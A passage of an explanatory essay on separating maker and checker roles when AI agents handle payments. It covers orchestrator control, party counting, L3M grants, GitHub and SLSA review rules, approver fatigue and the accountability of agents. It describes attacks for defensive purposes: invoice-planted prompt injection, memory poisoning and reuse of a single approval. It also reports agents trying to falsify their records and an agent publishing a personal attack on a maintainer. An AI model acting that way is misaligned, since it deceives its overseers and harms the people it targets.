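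An orchestrator may also misuse a genuine approval. In an early version of the system tested in the same paper, an agent could get an approval, swap the approved content and run the substitute. Without protection against this, the orchestrator could change the supplier's account number after the checker approved a payment to the old account. A later version let an agent use one approval twice, and blocked 77.8% of the attacks in that part of the test. It blocked all of them once each approval was valid for only one use.

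Acciarri and Sullivan, whose scenario involved agents that passed every access review, recommend treating the orchestration layer like any other financially significant system, with change management, access controls, monitoring and audits. Auditors would then at least examine the program that connects the accounts. The underlying problem predates agents, and *Role-Based Access Controls* describes separation of duty as "necessarily determined by conditions external to the computer system". For employees, those conditions are facts about the people behind the accounts, while for agents they include who controls the software behind them.

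### How many parties can complete the payment?

Computer scientists have a definition that goes further than comparing pairs of roles. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, describe a policy under which a sensitive task requires the cooperation of at least a certain number of users. Call that number k. Let D be the set of duties needed to complete the task, and R(u) the duties that user u has permission to perform. In the form that *The Authorization Policy Existence Problem* (2016) gives, the policy holds if every group V of fewer than k users lacks at least one duty:

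⋃ R(u) over all u in V ≠ D

To apply this to agents, a company has to replace permission with control. Let C(p) be the duties that a party p can perform itself or steer by changing how an agent performs them. A party is a person, a team with shared access, or a program such as the orchestrator. The company then finds the smallest set of parties whose C(p) together cover D. If that set has one member, the roles are not separated, however many identities there are.

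To work out C(p), the company lists the duties and asks who can perform each one and who can change the agent that performs it. The table lists six things to check, including the system prompt (the standing instructions an agent receives in every session).

| What a party controls | How it could obtain an approval |
|---|---|
| Credentials | Approve in the agent's name without running the agent |
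| System prompt | Tell the agent that a letter is enough proof of a new account |
| Model version | Switch to a model that approves more readily |
| Memory | Store a note that the supplier has confirmed the account |
| Task queue | Choose what the agent sees, or resubmit a refused payment |
| Administration | Give itself any of the powers above |

Suppose the payments team runs the three invoice agents under one orchestrator. The orchestrator can steer entry, approval and release, so it covers all of D and the smallest set has one member. The payments team can change the orchestrator, so the team alone also covers D. Adding a second approving agent under the same orchestrator would put another approval in the log, but the smallest set would still have one member.

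Now the company moves the approving agent to its treasury team. Treasury creates a separate blueprint, holds the credentials, and controls the agent's system prompt, model version and memory. The payment system, rather than the orchestrator, puts payments in the agent's queue. It also blocks the release of any payment the agent has not approved, because otherwise the payments team could skip the approval. The payments team now covers entry and release, and treasury covers approval. Neither can complete a payment alone, so the smallest set that can do so has two members.

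That result holds only if no administrator has power over both sides. If an IT administrator can add credentials to both blueprints, that person can complete the payment alone and the count returns to one. The same is true of anyone who can switch off the payment system's approval rule or direct both teams' agents. Most companies probably have at least one such administrator. They can split that person's powers, for instance by requiring treasury's consent before anyone changes the approving agent's credentials. If they can't, they should record the count as one.

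Someone with the checker's credentials can approve the payment directly, but someone who can only write to the checker's memory has less certain control, because the checker may not act on what they write. It is safer to count both as control until the company has tested whether memory access is enough to get a payment approved, especially if someone with that access can try repeatedly.

A strict reading also puts the developer of a hosted model on the list as a party that covers every duty, because the developer might be able to change the model behind both agents. The company can reasonably decide to trust a developer with no apparent interest in its invoices, but it should write that decision down. An impostor whose forged invoice fools both agents can also complete the payment alone, without controlling any of the six items. A count of two therefore does not show that the control will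 catch errors, and the company has to measure the agents' correlated errors separately.

### The case for giving each role its own agent

Splitting the roles can be worthwhile even when one team controls every agent. Microsoft's *Single agent or multiple agents* recommends several agents where a process crosses a security or compliance boundary. It describes the split between preparing and validating transactions in financial services as "enforcing separation of duties through architecture". The guidance includes no data on how well this works, but it explains that separate agents can each have fewer permissions than a single agent doing all the work, which limits the damage if an attacker compromises one of them.

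Separate identities limit what an attacker gains by taking over one agent. If a line planted in the invoice takes over an agent that can enter, approve and release payments, the impostor gets $48,200. If the agent can only enter payments, the payment is only queued, and the impostor still has to get it approved. An orchestrator that passes instructions along without checking them could undo much of this benefit.

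Some designers divide agents by what they read. ConductorOne's *Splitting AI Agents to Contain Prompt Injection* describes agents that approve or deny employees' requests for access to company systems. The company gave these agents different levels of clearance so that one compromised by a malicious request could not reach the most important controls. It based this design on the principle that a model that reads untrusted text should not also take privileged actions.

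*L3M* (Eisenach, George et al., 2026), an Amazon paper on a system for running agents, takes this idea further. An ordinary program gives a suspicious page to a temporary agent that has no access to files or the network, and asks it one question. The program treats any reply other than "yes" or "no" as "unclear". A company could use this method to check whether an invoice requests a change of bank account. An instruction planted in the invoice might still cause a wrong answer, but it could not instruct the approving agent to release the money.

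Separate identities also let an investigator see from the log which agent entered a payment and which approved it, and check what each had permission to do. In Microsoft's system, when an agent acts for a signed-in user, the token names both the user and the agent.

A log of actions may still leave out who authorised them. In O'Reilly's *Who Authorized That*, an email agent reads a financial report because another agent asked it to, and the log may show that one service called the other but not that anyone had authorised the delegation. For the invoice, the company would also need to keep the orchestrator's message to the checker and the version of the system prompt in force at the time. Without them, an investigator would see who approved the payment but not that the orchestrator had told the checker the account was genuine.

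Microsoft notes that each handoff between agents takes time, and that each agent needs its own prompts and monitoring. More agents also mean more credentials to protect. Microsoft therefore suggests first testing a single agent that switches between roles such as planner, reviewer and executor, rather than assuming that each role needs its own agent.

That is sensible advice for many tasks, but not for approving payments, because models were most lenient towards their own work when they judged it in the same session. Microsoft's guidance gives compliance boundaries priority over such a test, so a company following it would use separate agents for the invoice from the start. But the guidance doesn't restrict who controls the workflow connecting them, so the company could follow it exactly and still have a smallest set of one.

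### Can agents approve by routing through each other?

Kovrr, a company that sells AI governance software, objects in its blog post *Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) that agents can approve their own requests "by routing through each other." In Kovrr's example, one agent drafts payment instructions, another checks their format and a third submits whatever passes. Each agent's permission looks modest, but together they can pay anyone as long as the instruction is formatted correctly, even though nobody decided to give them that power.

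*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* accepts the objection and concludes that if agents can approve each other's actions, separation between them becomes self-approval. Its experiments did not test agents working together, so this conclusion is an argument rather than a finding. A commentary by ctoadvisor in *Agentic Separation of duties* argues more broadly, warning of an "illusion of separation of duties" when agents that write, review and approve work share the same model, orchestration layer and permissions.

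The objection is correct when the maker can call the checker, write its task and treat the reply as permission to proceed, but it does not apply to every pair of agents. If treasury controls the checker and the payment system fills its queue, the maker cannot direct the checker to approve a payment. The maker can still try to persuade or mislead the checker, as a dishonest clerk can with a supervisor.

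Kovrr proposes putting agents that propose actions and agents that approve them in different trust tiers, with no delegation path from the first to the second. The maker could still submit a payment for approval, but it could not start the checker or delegate authority to it. This is a good rule, but read literally it misses the most common problem, which is an orchestrator that calls both agents. In that case one program directs both, even though no delegation path runs from the maker to the checker. Reviewers should therefore also look for any party with a delegation path to both agents.

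Listing all the agents may be difficult. Kovrr warns that a workflow can create and abandon hundreds of temporary agents in a single run, none of them in any register. For the smallest-set test, a company can attribute these agents' duties to whichever party can create them, instead of counting each agent. If the maker can create an agent with permission to approve payments, the maker already covers both duties.

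### Agents that can grant authority but not to themselves

In L3M, each agent has a grant, a record of what it may do, which it cannot edit. A person writes the first grant. An agent can create child agents and give them some of its own authority. When an agent requests a child, the system checks the agent's grant and refuses the request if the child would receive any authority the agent lacks. Eisenach and colleagues proved properties of these checks mathematically, including that no agent can grant authority to itself.

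Banning agents from granting themselves authority would not be enough without the other limits. Suppose the maker can enter payments and the checker can approve them. If agents could share permissions freely, the checker could give the maker permission to approve, and the maker would have both duties without having granted itself anything. L3M prevents this because agents pass authority to their children, not their peers.

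Under the same rules, an agent that sets up both roles must hold the permissions for both. Suppose L3M included permissions for entering and approving payments. A parent could create a maker with one and a checker with the other, and neither child could acquire the other's permission. But the parent can grant only authority that it has, so it must hold both permissions. It can therefore complete the payment alone, which means the smallest set of agents able to do so has one member.

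To get two parties, the company would need two separate trees of agents, connected only through the payment system. The payments team would write the first grant for the maker's tree, and treasury would write the first grant for the checker's. The company would still have to ensure that no administrator could change both grants. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not cover later changes by a person, and that someone can give one agent a harmful combination of permissions without the system blocking or flagging it.

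L3M also restricts several of the other items in the table. Agents can edit their own copies of their instructions, but only a person can publish the shared version that new agents start from. By default, two children of the same parent cannot send each other messages, which closes one channel a maker could use to influence a checker. The system fills in the sender's name on each message, so the maker could not pose as treasury.

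Some of L3M's checks apply to any agent's actions. Before an agent does something that nobody can undo and no permission limits in advance, a second model with no tools reviews the request. If the reviewer objects and the agent and reviewer still disagree after a further exchange, a person decides. If nobody is present, the system refuses the request. L3M treats an unclear reply or an unreachable reviewer as an objection, unlike the earlier software that recorded a failed review as complete.

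But the reviewer may run on the same model as the agent if the company hasn't chosen a smaller one, and people can turn the review off or approve everything in advance. A payment could also escape review under the normal settings, because L3M lets an agent use any network address a person has already approved without reviewing it again. If the bank's payment service were at one of those addresses, the system might treat sending $48,200 to a new account as an approved use of the network. To prevent this, the company would have to add a separate approval for the payment itself and give treasury control of it.

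## What if one person operates the agents in both roles?

A company can give the maker and the checker separate accounts, models and administrators and still let one employee direct both agents. The $48,200 payment then depends on that employee alone, which is what segregation of duties exists to prevent. Cases where an employee approves what his own agent prepared, or where one employee's agent approves what another employee's agent prepared, are harder to judge.

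| Who prepares | Who approves | Who must take part in a fraud | Whose mistakes the approver might catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's agent | Clerk's second agent | The clerk | The first agent's, and perhaps the clerk's |
| Clerk's agent | Clerk | The clerk | The agent's |
| Clerk's agent | Supervisor's agent | The clerk, if he can mislead the supervisor's agent | The clerk's and his agent's |

A dishonest clerk who directs both agents can commit fraud without an accomplice. If the clerk is honest, the approving agent may still catch some mistakes, within the limits of its model and the evidence it has. But the clerk decides what happens when it objects.

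If the approving agent belongs to the supervisor and the clerk cannot change its instructions, two people control the payment. The clerk still does not have to reveal his plan to anyone. He can write "new account confirmed with supplier" in the comment field and see whether the agent accepts it. In the earlier example, where an auditor would catch him 5% of the time and the sanction was worth $300,000, the fraud becomes unprofitable only if the supervisor has more than about a 9% chance of finding out about the attempt. A supervisor who gets only a weekly total of approved payments probably won't find out, so her agent has to send her any suspicious payments.

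### Is the agent a tool or the maker?

A clerk who approves a payment prepared by his own agent can describe the arrangement in two ways. He can call the agent a tool, like a spreadsheet, which means he prepared the payment himself and is checking his own work. He can also call the agent the maker, because it chose the steps and judged the evidence. Under that description he is the checker, and the payment has had the two parties that the procedure requires.

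How the company should describe the agent depends on what the approval is for. If it is meant to deter fraud, the company should treat the agent as a tool, because calling it the maker does not add a colleague who might report a dishonest clerk.

The case for treating the agent as the maker is stronger when the goal is to catch errors. If the agent misreads a digit of the account number, the clerk may well notice, because he did not make that mistake himself. He may also remember that this supplier always calls before changing anything. But his review mainly catches mistakes that arose after he gave the instruction. If he believed the forged letter and told the agent to use the new account, he will see the account he expected and approve the payment.

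Even an honest operator may want the payment to go through. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that the person overseeing an agent not benefit when its output is approved. A clerk who is judged by how many invoices he clears does benefit, so he has less reason to look for problems than a supervisor who isn't judged that way.

Finance executives interviewed for CFO Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority* want a person in the process, but not all of them specify which person. Kenneth Paqvalén, finance chief of the software company Aptitude, wants human approval of accounting entries that AI prepares, which deals mainly with errors. An operator who approved his own agent's entries would satisfy that rule as stated. Dean Quiambao, a partner at the accounting firm Armanino, goes further with a rule that deals with fraud. He wants companies to separate the employees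 who configure AI tools from those who approve the results. Both recommendations are professional opinions rather than evidence.

### How GitHub and SLSA count the operator

Software teams face the same question when a developer asks an agent to write code. GitHub's coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, puts its work into a pull request. If the project requires approvals, approval from the developer who asked for the work "won't count toward the required number" and another reviewer must approve, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*.

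GitHub also applies the rule to automations, which start the agent on a schedule or in response to an event. It attributes the resulting work to the person who created the automation, and that person cannot approve it. The agent cannot approve or merge its own pull requests either.

GitHub says the rule maintains the controls a project expects from required approvals. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, a training page, adds that the rule ensures an independent review. Without it, a developer who may not approve his own code could have the agent write the code and then approve it himself. The rule has no effect on projects that do not require approvals. In those projects, a human must still review and merge the agent's work, but apparently that person can be the developer who requested it.

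A newer feature could weaken this protection. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (September 2026) announced that Copilot's reviewing agent can submit an approval that counts toward the required number. The feature is in public preview and off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. The announcement does not say whether the reviewing agent can approve the coding agent's work. If it can, and a project requires only one approval, a developer could ask one agent for a change, have the other approve it, and merge it without involving a second person. A company that turns the feature on should test this first.

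SLSA's *Source*, part of a community-developed framework for protecting software from tampering, sets a stricter rule. At its highest level, two "trusted persons", whom SLSA defines as humans, must agree to every change in a protected part of the code. They can be the person who uploads the change and a reviewer, or two reviewers. The aim is to stop any one person from making a change that subverts the organisation's intent.

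SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, a working draft, describes a person who controls both a robot account and a personal one, and so can propose a change with one and approve it with the other. Under the draft, organisations should track everyone who can do this. The common solutions it lists include barring robot accounts from contributing or reviewing code, and requiring more human reviews when those accounts do either.

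Under SLSA's rule, a change needs the developer and someone else, whether the agent is a tool or the maker. If the agent is a tool, the developer is the uploader, so a different person must review the change. If the agent is the uploader, it does not count as a trusted person, so two people must review the change, and the developer can be one of them. A company can apply the same rule to the $48,200 payment by having the clerk check his agent's work and the supervisor approve it.

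SLSA allows exceptions for a "trusted robot", such as Dependabot, a program that updates the outside software a project relies on. To qualify, the robot must have an identity and code that no single person can influence. An AI agent fits this exception poorly, because its operator can change what it does with an instruction, without changing its code. The working draft also discourages exceptions more than the current standard does, recommending review by two people even for changes that robots write.

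### Can the approver keep up?

Requiring a second person helps only if that person has time to review the work. If the supervisor spends six hours a day approving 60 payments, she has six minutes for each, enough to open the file and call the supplier when an account has changed. If agents let the clerks prepare 600 payments, she has 36 seconds for each, and she will drop the calls first.

In June 2025, the technology chief of a software company told engineers to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, output per developer had nearly doubled, and about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled.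 Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved without comment.

Neither the share of changes that developers later reversed nor the rate of later fixes rose. This is evidence that quality need not collapse when people review less. The automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or the people may never have caught much. These rates don't measure fraud, since a developer who hides something harmful in a change has no reason to reverse it. The data also come from a single company that was unusually well supplied with AI tools.

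Developers elsewhere report the same pressure. Most respondents to a survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) said that AI-written pull requests had given them more to review. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers linked the extra work to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. The paper also cites the software company StrongDM, whose instructions to its agents forbid human review of code.

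Sending the supervisor every payment may therefore weaken the control. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request and becomes more likely to approve without looking. In the model, the safest policy is to send the reviewer only some of the agent's actions. The paper did not test the model on people, so a company cannot use it to determine how many payments are too many.

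### What people do with an approval request

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested human approval by having 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

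One group decided on every action. A second group decided only on the actions a model referred to them, which included all seven that went too far. The third group began by setting standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| Arrangement | Average requests per person | Excessive actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides on every action | 18.0 | 96 of 238 (40%) |
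| Model refers some actions to the person | 10.0 | 142 of 308 (46%) |
| Person sets rules first | 10.9 | 133 of 199 (67%) |

Fatigue probably doesn't explain the 40%, because eighteen requests are too few to exhaust anyone. People in that group spent about eight seconds on each decision. Those who set rules had fewer requests but were no more careful. They chose "ask" 81% of the time, which put off the decision, and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they saw.

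If a clerk approved his agent's bad payments at the 40% rate, about 200 of 500 would go through. The comparison is rough, because the participants had no money at stake and may have welcomed some of the extra actions. Nearly nine in ten people in the first group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would consider helpful, but approval rates for the other six actions ranged from 21% to 35%. The group that set rules also included people Yan recruited later and did not assign at random, so its higher rate is less certain.

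The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar requests. Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. Because the study covers only failures, it does not show how often automatic approval is harmless.

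Approving fewer actions by hand can also be a sign of experience. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes data from Anthropic in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted their agents more often. Watching an agent and stepping in may suit a programmer who can undo a bad edit. It suits payments less well because the $48,200 may have left the account before the supervisor steps in.

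The request may leave out what the approver needs. In 31 of the file reports, users had seen requests that contained too little information, such as a command to run a script with no description of what the script would do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. A payment form shows the supplier, the amount and the account number, but not that the account changed yesterday or how the clerk confirmed the change.

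### Do experts resist a wrong recommendation?

An agent that prepares a payment is also recommending it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The report describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort. Rejecting a payment commonly takes extra effort too, because the software lets the supervisor approve with one click but requires a written explanation to reject.

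Specialists also sometimes follow bad advice from AI systems. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. In 560 assessments with advice, the experts replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one 38 times, or about 7%. They corrected a wrong judgment 29 times, so on this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good. Under time pressure, the experts did not follow bad advice more often, but their errors were larger when they did.

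That 7% understates the danger of a wrong recommendation, because the 560 assessments include ones where the AI system was right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found similarly low rates, 3.9% and 9.0%, in two samples from West Point and the general public. In both studies, people formed their own view before they saw the advice. A supervisor who opens a finished payment has no earlier view to defend. The company could give her one by asking her to look up the supplier's account before the software shows her the agent's entry.

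The evidence for automation bias is also mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field, and the bias was much weaker in those of the nine that did the same. A supervisor who knows the suppliers and has to explain her approvals may therefore do much better than Yan's participants, at least until she has too much to review.

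A company can check whether its approvers still exercise judgment. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests tracking whether they disagree with the agent less often over time. A decline may only mean that the agent has improved, so the company also needs to question the approvers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes oral examinations at AI laboratories to establish what people understood when they approved work. The same sampling arithmetic applies to payments. If the supervisor cannot explain a quarter of her approvals, asking about 17 chosen at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one she cannot explain. If she cannot explain 5%, the same chance requires asking about 90. Nobody has yet shown that such examinations improve reviews.

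### Tracing both actions to one person

SLSA's working draft says the framework does not address reviewers who approve without looking, or two trusted people who collude. Good records can show whether two people were involved, but they can't prevent either problem.

To find that out, an auditor has to follow the payment's entry and its approval back to the people behind them. Suppose the clerk sent one agent the invoice and had earlier set up an automation that runs the other. The auditor would need these records:

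| Record | Entry of the payment | Approval of the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Payables agent | Approvals agent |
| Operator | Clerk | Clerk |
| Delegation | Clerk's message with the invoice | Automation that the clerk created in March |
| Human approver | Not required | None |

An ordinary payment log would contain only the first row, which shows two parties. The second row shows that one operator controlled both. The delegation records show how the operator gave each agent its authority, and the auditor can use them to check that this authority came from the named operator.

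GitHub keeps most of this information for its coding agent. It lists the agent as the author of each change and the developer who requested the work as co-author. Each change has a digital signature, which confirms that it came from the agent and that nobody has altered it since, and links to the agent's session log. An auditor can compare the co-author with the person who approved the pull request.

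GitHub attributes an automation's work to the person who created it, but a colleague may have rewritten its instructions since. If the clerk edits an automation that the supervisor created, the log could list the supervisor as the operator of an agent that the clerk now directs. The company should therefore also record every change to an automation's instructions and who made it.

The approval record must also distinguish a person's decision from an agent's. If the supervisor's agent works through her login, its approvals look like hers. Tokens that name both the user and the agent, as Microsoft's do, avoid this. The record should include the amount and account number the approver saw, so that an auditor can check them against the payment.

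Someone has to connect accounts to people. SLSA calls for authenticated identities but does not require organisations to link them to legal names, because many open-source contributors use pseudonyms. An early version had the software's producer match accounts to trusted persons, which is closer to what an accounts department needs. Even inside one company, this matching can be incomplete. When He and colleagues matched developers to personnel records by name and email, they reached about 91% coverage. An auditor cannot rule out that an unmatched account belongs to someone who already has another.

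Once the records name the person operating each agent, the company can catch this problem without waiting for an audit. Payment software that already blocks an approval when the two account names match could also compare the operators, and hold the $48,200 until someone other than the clerk approves it.

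## Can an AI agent be held accountable for an approval?

If records name the operators of both agents, a company knows whom to question after a bad payment. It still has to decide what those people are accountable for, and whether the approving agent can be held accountable for any of it in their place.

### What a supervisor takes on

Suppose a supervisor approved the $48,200 payment and the money went to the impostor. The finance director asks her why she approved it. She has to reply, he can challenge her reply, and if he thinks she was careless, she may lose her job.

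Their meeting has every part of accountability as defined in Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). An actor has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, which is a person or body entitled to an answer. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European government, but the definition fits an office equally well. Publishing information is not enough, because nobody in particular has to examine it. Bovens also requires that consequences be possible, though some scholars would accept an explanation and a debate as accountability. The consequences can be informal, such as a damaged public image, and need not follow every time.

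The supervisor must therefore be able to explain her approval, she risks discipline or a legal claim over it, and her reputation depends on how well she checks. She also has the authority to refuse. Bovens's definition does not mention this authority, but it would make little sense to blame her for a payment she could not have stopped.

### Can an agent explain its decision?

If the finance director asks an approving agent why it approved the payment, it will answer at once and keep answering follow-up questions. It may write that the letter carried the supplier's letterhead and the amounts matched the order, but he does not know whether those were the real reasons.

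*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) distinguishes explanations that readers find plausible from explanations that are faithful to the process behind a decision. Language models are good at giving plausible explanations, but these can leave out whatever drove the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives a reason to expect such omissions. A model produces its explanation in the same way as it produces its answers, without access to information about how it reached them. If the original session has ended, the finance director may be questioning a new instance, which can only read the old records and suggest why the earlier one approved.

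The company could make the agent write down its reasons when it decides. But *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that asking a model to explain itself may change its decision. The change could be an improvement, though a better decision still would not show that the written reasons were the real ones.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more optimistic. It proposes a test in which an observer sees a model's answer, with or without its explanation, and predicts how the model would answer a slightly changed version of the question. A faithful explanation should make the predictions more accurate, and the paper reports that models' explanations do improve them.

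An auditor can use a simple version of this test on a payment. Suppose the agent says it approved the payment because the new account number matched the one in the supplier's file. The auditor changes the number in the file and runs the approval again. If the agent still approves, the match did not determine its decision. Since a model can give different decisions on the same request, the auditor should run both versions several times.

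An agent is easier to examine than a person in one respect, because an examiner can give it the same decision again with no memory of the payment, which is impossible with the supervisor. People, like agents, also make up reasons after the fact. However, the supervisor takes a risk by lying to the finance director, and it is hard to find a similar risk for the agent.

### What could a sanction do to an agent?

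In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) defines accountability much as Bovens does and concludes that it requires sanctions. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) lists the sanctions available against a human agent: ending the relationship, legal penalties such as fines or the loss of a licence, and informal sanctions such as a bad reputation. AI agents do not by default value money or freedom, so it is unclear how fines or prison could deter them. The same is true of a bad reputation if the agent is not sensitive to it.

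People who work with AI tend to agree. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) analysed 15 papers and interviews with 27 AI professionals to find conditions under which nobody can answer for an AI system. One condition is that the actor at the centre of a claim cannot be sanctioned. Some interviewees treated this as obvious, including an engineering manager who said that "we cannot put an algorithm to jail."

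*How to Count AIs* (2026) disagrees. It argues that liability, asset seizure and reputational effects can influence an agent if they help or hinder its goals and it learns of them while working. The agent does not need to care about the law or money for its own sake. If its goal is to clear invoices and it learns that a wrong approval will get it suspended, it has a reason to be careful, because it cannot clear invoices while suspended.

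This is a fair reply to the claim that no penalty could affect an agent, but it does not show that a penalty would make a payment checker more careful. The company may discover the $48,200 loss weeks after the session that approved the payment has ended. It can threaten that session only through a line in the session's instructions, and the line has the same effect whether or not the company ever carries out the threat. Expecting a check can also backfire, as in the July attack on Hugging Face, where it led some agents to look for ways to falsify their records.

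Even people do not always respond to penalties as the deterrence model predicts. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) cites a study by Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) in which daycare centres began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, because they saw the fine as the price of doing so. According to the 2026 paper, nobody had systematically tested whether deterrence or a rival theory describes how language models behave.

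A company could run a small test by giving the checker the same forged letters with no stated penalty, a mild one and a severe one, and separately varying the wording of the rule. If clearer wording reduced approvals but a harsher penalty did not, the company should focus on improving the instructions.

Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, suggest that a company can respond to an agent that exceeds its authority by restricting its permissions, reconfiguring or retraining it, suspending it, or taking it out of service. These measures resemble employee discipline, except that dismissing a careless clerk also warns the other clerks. Suspending an agent stops it from approving another bad payment but does not change how other agents behave unless someone changes their instructions too.

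Some researchers would say this puts too much weight on punishment. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) argues that the broader purpose of accountability is learning, trust and better behaviour in future. Kun agrees that sanctions are only a means to better conduct, and adds a final step to the process, in which someone updates the AI system. This is persuasive for catching errors, because after the loss the company can stop every copy of the checker from accepting a letter as proof of a new account, which is faster than retraining a department.

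The argument is less persuasive for fraud, because the prospect that someone will correct the approving agent afterwards does not deter a clerk who wants to steal from the company.

An agent can stop a payment if the payment system releases nothing without its approval, and it has no career to protect when an impatient director wants the money sent. But if the director can edit the agent's instructions, he can change them to get the payment approved instead of pressuring the agent.

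### The company and its named owner

The agent has nothing comparable to lose, so a person behind it must have the incentive to prevent bad approvals. Most companies would start by naming an accountable owner, who answers for what the agent does.

American law already attributes much of what software does to the people and companies that use it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each action. *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an article by the law firm Proskauer, reports that the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the act. Under the act's central rule, which Massachusetts enacted as *Section 14*, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did.

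The company can therefore owe the price if its purchasing agent orders 100 units from the supplier's sales agent, even if no employee read the order. The Act's drafters regarded an electronic agent as a tool of whoever uses it, and expected the necessary intention to come from the people who program and use it. They foresaw that later programs might act more autonomously and left it to the courts to adapt.

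These rules are less useful for the stolen $48,200. They establish when a contract exists, but not who bears the loss from a fraud or which employee has to answer to the company. The Act also leaves bank transfers to a separate part of commercial law.

Regulators also direct their expectations at the firm. Chandrasekhar and colleagues argue that a company keeps all its legal and regulatory duties when it hands work to AI. They report that FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, and the federal banking agencies increasingly expect firms to address risks such as unauthorised actions and inadequate supervision. Kenneth Paqvalén, the finance chief who wants humans to approve entries that AI prepares, sees his own responsibility the same way. He told CFO Upside that if an AI system produces a wrong number, "it's still my name on the financial statements".

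Naming someone as an agent's owner does not ensure that they will inspect its work. Suppose inspection takes the owner 40 hours a year, which she values at $50 an hour, and lowers the yearly chance of a $48,200 loss from 10% to 4%. It costs $2,000 and saves the company $2,892 a year on average, so it is worth doing. But if a loss would cost the owner $20,000 in pay and prospects, inspecting saves her only $1,200 a year on average, so she has a reason to skip it if she has to find the 40 hours herself. The company can correct this by giving her paid time for the inspection and checking that she does it.

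### When nobody could foresee the approval

Naming an owner faces a philosophical objection. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. The operator of an ordinary machine accepts responsibility by using it as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from the manual. A machine that learns during operation fits neither case. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to office traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own program since delivery. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap because nobody had enough control over the machine to take responsibility for what it did.

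*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents, concluding that an agent might commit a crime for which nobody is responsible. An agent has no legal personhood, intent or capacity, so the law cannot hold it responsible. The developer cannot predict what the agent will do, and the user's request is only one of several influences on it, which also include the system prompt, its tools and other agents.

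An impostor who forges a letter is guilty of fraud whatever the agent did. For the company, the question is whether anyone was careless, and here the argument seems too strong. Anyone who lets a language model approve new bank accounts can foresee that it will accept some forgeries, even though nobody could foresee that it would accept this particular letter. The owner can therefore be responsible for failing to require a phone call. Matthias allows something similar in a footnote, where he says a manufacturer may be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without adequate warnings.

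Matthias also considers having a human expert verify the machine's results and take responsibility for them. Matthias rejects this for a system that diagnoses lung cancer, because the system is meant for places that have no expert. That reason does not apply to an accounts department with a supervisor available. The department may still decide that her time is too expensive, but it would then be choosing to leave the responsibility gap open.

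An owner who tested the agent, required the phone call and still suffered a loss is not to blame, as a defender of the responsibility gap can point out. The same is true of a careful supervisor deceived by the supplier's own bookkeeper. Not every loss has to be someone's fault, and Matthias notes that societies already spread the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. The control only requires that someone who can prevent careless approvals has a reason to do so.

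Some gaps in accountability come from missing records of who operates an agent. Nguyen and colleagues examined a case in which an agent built with the open-source software OpenClaw published a personal attack on the maintainer of the programming library matplotlib after its contribution to the library was rejected. The agent used a human-seeming identity online, and nobody could identify its operator for over a week. A company can avoid this version of the problem by denying unregistered agents access to its payment system.

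### Blaming whoever is nearest

When there is a responsibility gap, companies may also hold the wrong person responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent, which protects the system's reputation.

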